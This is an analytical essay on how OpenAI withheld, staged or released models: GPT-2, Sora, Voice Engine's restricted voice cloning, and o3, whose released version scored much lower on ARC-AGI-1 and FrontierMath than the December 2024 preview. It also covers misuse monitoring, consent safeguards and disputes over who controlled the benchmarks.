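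Companies were catching up too. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and the software company Salesforce released a large model called CTRL. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

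OpenAI thus held GPT-2 back for nine months, but the ability stayed scarce for only about six. For the last two months or so, anyone could download the students' version, a model of the same size. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and now runs Anthropic, says his company held Mythos back for four months.

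How long withholding a model works depends on how much a copy costs to make and how many groups can afford one. Every one of those groups also has to hold back, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If six groups each have an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that none does is about a quarter. In 2019, the software company Hugging Face kept its large GPT-2 model private, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, but another group's release was enough to make a comparable model publicly available.

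Better communication might have helped a little. The Brown students tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups' replications had progressed, because researchers keep unpublished work private and it was unclear whom to ask.

Cohen went further and told MIT Technology Review that withholding did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's results partly contradict that. Its 95 per cent detector used RoBERTa, a model that processes text but isn't designed to generate it, and it outperformed a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training it took a large supply of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had been publishing since May, but didn't require the model itself.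 Cohen was right, though, about research on how fine-tuning defeats detectors, which requires a model to fine-tune. Until August, only OpenAI's chosen partners had the larger ones.

### Hype, or practice for later

Critics in 2019 favored the publicity reading and thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. The press did make the story more dramatic. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", whereas OpenAI had written that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right. But OpenAI had invited the coverage by showing journalists the model. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, whose own researchers had released Grover in stages. He applauded OpenAI's intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

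Some of the disagreement was milder than the word "stunt" suggests. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release because nobody had yet made a thoughtful one. It did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

OpenAI replied that it was trying out a way of publishing risky research. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that releasing the model in stages had achieved little because it was so easy to copy, but that doing so might set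 a useful precedent.

This defence can hold even if GPT-2 was harmless, so the absence of misuse can't count against the decision. The test is whether other developers learned from the example, and some did. Grover's developers took a similar approach. Before releasing CTRL, Salesforce tried out a review process that grew from OpenAI's work with the Partnership on AI, an industry body. In 2023, Solaiman noted that some researchers still recommended staged release.

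OpenAI had presented the decision partly as a drill, but it had also made a claim about GPT-2 itself. In February it said it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications".

### What the missing misuse means

OpenAI looked for misuse by watching public websites, including anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It divided potential abusers by skill into pranksters and ideologues with little technical ability, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as government-sponsored ones.

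Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2, a small number of explicit plans, and no sign that anyone had written the necessary code. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The researchers attribute the talk to the press attention after the announcement, so the warning may have given some people the idea. Sponsored groups don't plan on public forums, and OpenAI admitted it lacked the resources to track them, though it did learn that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

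OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" is weaker evidence against the danger than it appears. For example, if the danger was real and gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would seriously misuse GPT-2 within nine months, and the monitoring had a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, OpenAI would still have seen nothing 82 per cent of the time. An observer who initially put the chance that the danger was real at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 45 per cent. The monitoring could hardly detect misuse by government-backed groups, so the lack of evidence should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger from them.

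Four explanations could account for the lack of reported abuse. OpenAI may have been wrong about what people would do with a text generator. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing. The abuse may have gone undetected, or the delayed release may have prevented it.

The delay is the least convincing of these. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, OpenAI hoped it would give them time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to language models. If the delay had only postponed misuse, the misuse should have appeared once the full model was public. For the delay to have prevented misuse for good, some defence must have been in place by then, and the detector wasn't good enough to use alone. Readers may have become more suspicious in the meantime, which OpenAI could have tested by running the Cornell survey in February and again in November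 with the same stories.

It is harder to tell whether little misuse of GPT-2 was seen because the model was weak or because monitoring was poor. The best evidence comes from GPT-3, its much stronger successor, which OpenAI offered from June 2020 through its own servers. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to abuse GPT-3. But the model had improved at the same time as OpenAI gained the ability to see what its users were doing, which it could not do with a model that people had downloaded.

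To separate the two effects, a developer could offer a weak and a strong model through the same servers and compare how often people tried to abuse each. If the weak one attracted as much abuse, OpenAI probably missed a lot of it in 2019. Researchers could also run a detector over spam and propaganda from 2019 and 2020, using it to find suspicious accounts rather than judge single posts, as the Middlebury team proposed.

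The GPT-3 record also suggests that OpenAI had partly misjudged how people would misuse its models. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but found many users promoting dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies, though spam had been on the 2019 list. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. A trial of longer answers showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater risk. If so, the Cornell study measured the wrong thing, because it tested whether people believed full-length news stories.

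The weakness of the model seems to me the likeliest main reason for the silence.

Solaiman and colleagues found that producing convincing messages in bulk with GPT-2 took a lot of human supervision, and a spammer who has to check every message saves little work by automating them. OpenAI expected more abuse once text generators became more reliable. On this evidence, its warning was reasonable for text generators in general but premature for GPT-2, though nobody can rule out that a government used it secretly.

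### The argument over the lesson

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who believe that can only prepare for the jump by practising on present systems, so they treat those systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. The company now expected gradual progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

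Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused his former employer of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his posts on X, where he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also denied that a belief in sudden jumps had anything to do with the release.

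The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified its decision by listing particular misuses and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It also shared data or findings at each later step. But the announcement contained no plan to release the larger versions, so OpenAI's approach began to resemble iterative deployment only in May. OpenAI's 2025 account also has some support, since in 2019 Clark described GPT-2 as practice for AGI. But practising for AGI doesn't require believing that it will come suddenly, which is the belief Brundage denied.

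OpenAI seems to have changed its account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The page now calls the caution "outsized" and says OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model. By adding "initially", OpenAI concedes that the full model was later released, which was part of Brundage's point.

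Mowshowitz agrees that the fears about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He argues that nobody knew in 2019 what the model would make possible, and that releasing it in stages was a way to find out while OpenAI could still switch it off. But OpenAI could not have switched GPT-2 off, because it let people download every version it released. It could only have withheld the next version. It could switch off GPT-3, which ran on its own servers.

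Brundage was more worried about the next release decision than about the history, because he thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying a release. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from each release works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them, but that the next system may differ greatly from the last.

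GPT-2 shows how much a release decision can depend on which side has the burden of proof. After nine months of surveys, fine-tuning experiments and monitoring forums, OpenAI could not have proved the full model either dangerous or safe. It would have had to release the model in February if withholding it required proof of danger, and would still have been withholding it in November if releasing it required proof of safety.

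## Does release follow a promise of safeguards? Sora and Voice Engine

In 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, which makes video from a written description, and Voice Engine, the voice-copying tool. Unlike the downloadable GPT-2, both ran on OpenAI's own servers, where it could add safeguards even after release.

OpenAI showed Sora on February 15, 2024, and Voice Engine six weeks later. Each time, it warned that people might use the model to deceive others, let a small group try it first, and described the safeguards it had in mind. It released Sora to paying customers that December. But 32 months after the Voice Engine preview, OpenAI still lets only selected customers copy a voice from a recording.

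OpenAI had worded the two announcements differently from the start. It said it would do safety work on Sora before putting the model into its products, which implied that a release would follow. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) left open "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". OpenAI therefore broke no promise by withholding Voice Engine, but a reader who noticed only the similar warnings would have expected it to release both models.

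### Sora's route to the public

The first version of Sora could make minute-long videos, according to Windows Central's *It often generates unrealistic physics and struggles with complex actions*. OpenAI chose which clips to publish. Over the following months it gave access to red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden material, and to artists, designers and film-makers.

In November 2024, some of these early users protested by leaking access to Sora on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Neurohive's *Sora Turbo* recounts their complaint that a company valued at $150 billion relied on them for unpaid testing and paid little for promotional work. They objected to how OpenAI treated its testers, not to the model's risks. Still, the complaint about promotion somewhat supports the publicity reading, because it implies that early access served partly to advertise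 a product nobody could buy.

OpenAI opened Sora to ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, in a faster version called Sora Turbo. The Plus subscription covered up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, and the $200-a-month Pro plan allowed ten times as much use, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*. Videos could run up to 20 seconds, a third of the length the company had shown in February.

The released tool also looked less impressive. OpenAI warned that it "often generates unrealistic physics" and had trouble with complicated actions in longer clips. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, described doors that moved impossibly, objects that changed shape and results that ignored the instructions, and compared the tool to "a very expensive slot machine". These faults don't prove that Sora Turbo was worse than the February model, and only the early testers could compare the two on the same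 request. Windows Central notes that the earlier version had also struggled with physics and with cause and effect, and even an unreliable model can produce enough good clips for a demonstration.

Running cost clearly mattered, because OpenAI said at the launch that it was still working to make the technology affordable. KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here, with a Turbo version to boot* cites reports that the first Sora needed about ten seconds to produce one second of video. In OpenAI's demonstration, Sora Turbo made four ten-second clips at once in 72 seconds, so someone waiting for a single clip would have saved less than half a minute. Total output per second rose more than fivefold, but OpenAI may have achieved some of that by running the clips on more chips. Demand still exceeded capacity, and The Algorithmic Bridge reported that OpenAI was switching sign-ups on and off while it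 added computing power.

Safety testing also took up part of the wait. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes red teamers in nine countries who made more than 15,000 test generations between September and December 2024. That work began about seven months after the first videos appeared, so it can't explain the whole delay, although testers may have examined earlier versions before then.

OpenAI dealt with Sora's most sensitive use, making videos of people, mainly by withholding it. At launch only a small group of invited testers could make such videos while the company worked on concerns about deepfakes and stolen likenesses, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). The system card describes the limit more narrowly, as a restriction on uploading pictures of faces. Users had to be adults, and OpenAI had "no timetable"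 for releasing Sora in Britain and some other parts of Europe, TheWrap's *OpenAI Launches Sora Video Generator With 'Many Limitations'* reported. Gregory, who runs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, wrote in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* (2024) of both excitement and fear at the launch, and thought there was still time to prepare for realistic fakes.

By then customers could choose from other video generators. Neurohive names Runway, Luma AI and several Chinese rivals, including Kling, MiniMax's Hailuo and a tool from Tencent. Some of these had come out while OpenAI was still testing Sora, so the public could make short AI videos before it could use Sora, though perhaps not as good as the February clips.

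### Released, then withdrawn

OpenAI followed up with a stronger model, Sora 2, on September 30, 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls the original Sora "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to OpenAI's first, primitive text generator. The description is modest for a model whose clips had caused a stir, and OpenAI gave it only when it had a better model to offer.

Sora 2 added matching dialogue and sound effects, and OpenAI built a social app around it. Access was initially by invitation only. The company blocked all video uploads and restricted pictures that showed realistic people, according to its system card, *Sora 2*. But users could appear in one another's clips through a feature called cameo. OpenAI later let them animate photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had agreed, SecurityBrief UK reported. In 2024, the company had kept most users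 from depicting people.

The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 on the US App Store, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). On March 24 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and website and September 24 for the API. The website was open to the public for less than 17 months and the app for about seven.

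OpenAI shut down Sora mainly for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading developer was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on products for businesses. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) also recalled the alarm Sora had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney and dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* described a licence under which Sora was to have produced clips with Disney's characters from early 2026.

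Google and xAI kept selling video generation. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering a return.

### A withheld ability inside a public product

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, ChatGPT users had already been listening to it for six months. According to OpenAI, the model learned in training to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text. To produce speech, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the person in a 15-second sample would say the words. OpenAI doesn't retrain the model for each speaker.

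The six preset voices for developers were therefore copies too, made from short recordings of professional actors. Willison (2024), who had built a tool with them, was surprised to learn this the following June. OpenAI held back general access to voice copying, which would have let customers supply their own recordings. Meanwhile, it could earn money from the model and learn how well it ran, but it could learn much less about abuse because no customer could choose whose voice to copy.

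OpenAI came close to taking that step. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that the company planned to add the feature to its API on March 7, 2024, under the name Custom Voices. It had set prices and planned to admit 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. OpenAI did not launch the feature that day. According to Fortune, the company applied to trademark the name Voice Engine just over a week before the March 29 preview, so it probably still had commercial plans after missing the launch date.

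OpenAI had planned for 100 developers, but only about ten had access by the time of the preview, and outsiders could not sign up. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had scaled back its plan after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers, according to The Japan Times. The original plan and the price list suggest that OpenAI wanted more than publicity.

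The chosen partners included HeyGen, which used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island. Doctors at Lifespan used the soundtrack of a school video to recreate the voice of the young patient who had made it, after she lost her voice to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

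OpenAI wanted two more safeguards for any wider release, by any supplier: a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, governments to consider protections for people's voices, the public to learn about AI deception, and the industry to adopt ways of tracing where a recording came from. OpenAI didn't control these changes, so it couldn't schedule them as it could its own safety tests, and it never said how far they had to go before it would release the feature.

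### Voice copying in late 2026

OpenAI has kept the restriction on newer speech technology. GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, could produce speech directly, but OpenAI also limited it to preset voices. In March 2025 the company released a new speech model built on GPT-4o, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* reported that support for custom voices would come later. OpenAI said it would explore this "in ways that align with our safety standards", according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces next-generation audio models to power voice agents*.

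OpenAI did release Custom Voices, but only to selected customers. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" but cited safety as the reason for this limit. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) left the limit in place. In July 2026, CMOtech US reported that ChatGPT's own voice feature uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitating real people.

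To copy a voice, an approved customer has to upload two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a set sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the two speakers don't match. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. Any API customer can create up to 100 voices from a written description, such as a warm, unhurried adult voice, as long as the description doesn't ask for a named person.

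So OpenAI has built the consent check it called for in 2024. It has also made progress on tracing. Since July 31, 2026, it has watermarked speech from its GPT-Live models and offered a public tool for detecting the mark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Its instructions to customers don't mention a no-go list. General release has not followed, and OpenAI may soon retire Voice Engine itself. According to Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026), OpenAI will shut off models including tts-1 on January 6, 2027. The tts-1 model dates from the speech service that Voice Engine powered in 2023.

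People who want to copy a voice can use other companies' models. Google added voice copying to its API in September 2026. The customer supplies a 30-second sample and a recording of the speaker's consent, and Google checks that the two voices match (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Qwen3-TTS needs only a few seconds of audio, and because people can download it and run it themselves, nobody can enforce a consent check. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes looking for a distinctive narrator for a game he was making with his children and experimenting with 28 seconds of his own conference talk.

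### Why the endings differed

Safeguards alone don't explain the difference. OpenAI released Sora before it was ready to let most users depict people, and it has kept voice copying restricted even though a consent check now exists.

The two cases also look more alike when compared by ability instead of product name. Sora without real people, released in December 2024, was roughly equivalent to Voice Engine with preset voices, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. In both cases, OpenAI sold the general ability but withheld the ability to imitate a particular person. The cases diverged later, when OpenAI let ordinary users imitate faces but not voices. It also required less proof for video, where a user's declaration was enough, than it does for voice, where approved customers must supply a matching recording.

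If running cost had decided which model OpenAI released, it would have released Voice Engine and held back Sora. Voice Engine was a small model, and Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* put its planned price at about $1 for an hour of speech. OpenAI instead released Sora, the more expensive model, then closed it because it used too much computing power. Voice Engine was also close enough to finished in March 2024 to have prices and a launch date, which counts against ordinary lag as the reason OpenAI held it back.

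Competition doesn't explain the pattern either. Start-ups were already selling voice copying when OpenAI decided not to. If competing products usually pushed OpenAI to release its own, Voice Engine should have come out before Sora. Rivals in video may have hurried Sora's release, but they didn't keep OpenAI in the video market in 2026.

Sora and Voice Engine both carried serious legal risk. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out the questions that Sora raised about privacy, likeness and copyright. OpenAI released Sora despite them. The actress Scarlett Johansson also accused OpenAI of modelling a ChatGPT voice called Sky on hers. OpenAI denied it but withdrew the voice, as Speech Technology's *2024 Speech Industry Award Winner OpenAI Breaks More Molds with Voice Introductions* recalls. The dispute became public in May 2024, so it can't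 have caused the decision in March, though it may have made OpenAI more careful afterwards. Google has since offered voice copying under much the same law.

The danger of misuse is a better explanation. A copied voice can deceive people over the telephone, where they have little else to identify the caller by. In early 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and BGR cites reports that voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of that year. Labels are also less useful on a call. Many Sora videos carried a moving watermark that any viewer could see, but someone who thinks their grandson is calling for bail money won't run the call through a detection tool.

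Fraudsters could buy voice cloning from other companies, so OpenAI's restraint protected people only if its product would have made fraud noticeably easier. Its low price is the best reason to think it would have. Slator compared OpenAI's $1 an hour with $11 for 100,000 characters at ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. An hour of speech takes roughly 50,000 characters, so OpenAI would have charged about a fifth as much. But a consent check would stop many of the fraudsters drawn by the price. They could fake the consent recording with another company's tool, but then they would hardly need OpenAI's. The case for restricting voice copying to selected customers was therefore stronger in 2024 than it is now that OpenAI has the check and free alternatives exist.

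Commercial value could explain the continuing restriction just as well. OpenAI had no video product to sell until it released Sora, but it could sell preset voices without selling voice copying. Salama describes the customers for Custom Voices as organisations that want a distinctive "brand voice" for a support agent or an avatar. Such businesses are used to dealing with a sales team, so OpenAI may lose little by turning everyone else away. According to AIwire (2024), Altman also cared about video because it helps AI learn about the real world and so matters for building AGI. That better explains why OpenAI built Sora than why it sold it. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that the Sora team continued this research after the closure, now with a focus on robots.

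I think caution explains the decision of March 2024, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had already priced and attributed the change to the outsiders it had consulted. I am much less certain why the feature has stayed restricted since then. The election that worried OpenAI in 2024 ended long ago. OpenAI could be selling voice copying only to vetted businesses because it fears fraud or because it has little to gain from individual customers, and it has published neither sales figures for Custom Voices nor counts of attempted abuse. Its next move may be more informative. If OpenAI opens the feature soon after losing customers to Google, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If it waits until banks no longer accept a voice as proof of identity, that will be better evidence of caution.

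## Is the released model the one that was shown? The case of o3

OpenAI released o3 under the name it had announced, 117 days after showing it. But when outsiders tested the released model, it scored far lower than first reported on the two tests that had made the announcement famous.

### What OpenAI showed in December 2024

One of those tests, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two tries to get every square right. François Chollet, the AI researcher who published the test in 2019, wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, so each has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. Language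 models had scored far lower, with GPT-3 at zero in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5 per cent in 2024.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and ARC Prize put the cost within the $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5 per cent. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which came out the same day. Fortune (2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Chollet said it had not, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

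The other test, FrontierMath, consists of several hundred original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2 per cent, against a previous best of about 2 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). ARC Prize had run its own test on o3, but the FrontierMath score came from OpenAI.

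### What an answer cost

ARC Prize estimated the cost of each puzzle by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that o3 processed and multiplying by a price per token. Since o3 wasn't on sale, ARC Prize used another model's price, and it has revised that choice twice.

The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* reported the first estimate, about $20 a puzzle for the six-attempt run. At the same rate, the 1,024-attempt run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which was about ten times higher and raised the estimates to roughly $200 and $34,000 a puzzle. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gave the current estimates of $26 and $4,560.

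At the March 2025 price, the six-attempt run would have cost about $20,000 in total, twice the limit it had been credited with meeting. All of these figures are based on list prices for other products, which include whatever profit OpenAI hoped to make on them, so none of them is what OpenAI spent.

### Cancelled, then released

OpenAI first planned to release a smaller model, o3-mini, in late January 2025 and the full o3 later. In the meantime, it invited safety researchers to apply for early access. *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch* (Waters, 2025) reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, then said o3 was on track for February or March.

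On February 12, Altman cancelled the release. "We will no longer ship o3 as a standalone model," he wrote, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI would instead build o3 into GPT-5, a single system that would automatically vary how long it reasoned. Altman said OpenAI's range of models had become too complicated, and did not mention danger or running cost as reasons.

OpenAI then changed its mind again and released o3 separately on April 16, with a smaller model called o4-mini. If it had kept to the February plan, nobody could have compared the product with the demonstration, because o3 would have been part of a larger system and a low score could have been blamed on some other part of it.

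### The retests

ARC Prize tested the released o3 within a week, on the same type of unpublished puzzles. Customers could set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The table, based on ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), combines these results with those from December.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| December preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | 57 million tokens a puzzle |
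| December preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | 335,000 tokens a puzzle |
| Released o3, high | No official score | Answered 37 of 100 puzzles, 82% of them correctly |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | Answered 93 of 100; the other seven count as wrong |
| Released o3, low | 41% | |

Even if the medium setting had solved all seven puzzles it failed to answer, it would have reached only 60 per cent. The high setting is harder to judge because it usually timed out or returned nothing. The 37 puzzles it did answer were not a fair sample, since it tended to answer the easier ones first. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give it about 30 per cent. ARC Prize regarded the 82 per cent as an upper limit at best and kept the result off its leaderboard.

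Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own retest on April 18, two days after the release. The released o3 solved about 10 per cent of FrontierMath. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini at its high setting and o4-mini, did better, according to Candid.Technology.

### Why the scores fell

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The preview could read only text, while the released version could also interpret images. Because the retests measured a different model with the same name, they are not evidence that OpenAI misreported the December model's results.

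Part of the difference came from tuning the model for customers. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made it faster, cheaper to run and "more useful in general". Chatbot users want quick, readable answers much more often than help with grid puzzles, and training a model to give such answers can make it worse at the puzzles. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has quantified this effect.

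The released model also had less test-time compute, which is the computing power used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it has a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in six attempts, and is almost certain to get one in 1,024. It then has to identify the right answer. It could choose the most common answer, since wrong answers tend to differ from one another, or check each proposed rule against the example grids. Chollet could only speculate about how o3 did this, but suspected that a second model scored its lines of reasoning.

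The extra attempts improved o3's score less than one might expect. Going from six attempts to 1,024 cut its errors from 24.3 per cent of the puzzles to 12.5 per cent, or about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the test, estimates that a tenfold increase in cost typically adds 15 points.

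The number of attempts therefore explains only about a third of the fall on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 at medium scored 34.5 points below the December record. The gap between the preview's two runs accounts for 11.8 of those points. The other 22.7 are the gap between the preview's cheaper run and the released model, and could come from any mixture of the new model, the product tuning, shorter reasoning and different training. Computing power probably contributes to this second gap too, because ARC Prize says that every released setting was smaller than the version it had tested.

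Training on the test's practice material may have helped the preview too. ARC Prize publishes 400 training puzzles to teach the basic ideas, such as counting and symmetry, and OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of them. This was allowed. Each puzzle has a different rule, so the preview could not have passed by memorising those answers, but it could have learned the format and the kinds of rule that Chollet likes. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the internet. Testing a version of the preview without this training would have shown how much it helped, but ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not yet done so.

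OpenAI's FrontierMath score may have come from a set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used a later set of 290, according to BusinessGhana. But this change can't explain the whole drop if the later set contained the earlier one. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. A model that solved those 45 and none of the 110 new problems would still score 15.5 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that Epoch AI found.

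A more likely explanation is that OpenAI used more computing power. Gülen (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said o3 passed 25 per cent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10 per cent. OpenAI therefore already had a result close to what customers would get, but put the higher one in the headline.

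OpenAI could separate these causes with a few more runs. It could give the released model six attempts at each puzzle and take the most common answer, then do the same with a version of the preview that had not been trained on the practice puzzles. Outsiders could run only the first test, because the preview was never released.

### Who owned the mathematics test

FrontierMath's value depended on its problems being new to every model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's funding of the test became public on the day of the o3 broadcast. A month later, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

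Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who could see the problems.

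Many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them, since its contract had not stopped it from saying that an AI company was the sponsor. But it defended the arrangement, saying that good tests are expensive, that clients normally own work they commission, and that it remained free to test any model and publish the results. The 50 reserved problems would let it check OpenAI's models against solutions that no developer had.

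Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI used them, and the scores make it unlikely that o3 had memorised most of the answers. If it had, it should have scored much more than 25 per cent, and its successor should not have dropped to 10 per cent. Subtler help is harder to rule out, because a developer that can see the problems can train a model on similar ones, or keep whichever version does best on them, without showing it the answers. Comparing o3's scores on the reserved problems with its scores on the rest would provide good evidence of whether the access helped.

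The test also contained errors that nobody could have known about in 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking hardly changed. The errors make the 25.2 per cent score a poor measure of o3's absolute ability, but they don't explain the fall in April, because the retest also used the uncorrected problems.

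Almost no outsiders could judge what the score meant anyway. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some of the test's problems were unexpectedly easy for AI, so a jump in the score could mean that a model had become much better at mathematics or that it had solved more of the easy problems. The writer, who could not see the problems, planned to wait for the next model's release and try it on a few of their own.

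### Was the December result misleading?

The ARC-AGI-1 score was sound as a research result. An outside organisation ran the test on puzzles it controlled. It published the number of attempts, the increase in computing power and OpenAI's use of the practice puzzles, and it released o3's answers on the public puzzles so that others could study the failures. Chollet also predicted that even the expensive setting might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version then in preparation, and the released o3 scored under 3 per cent on it.

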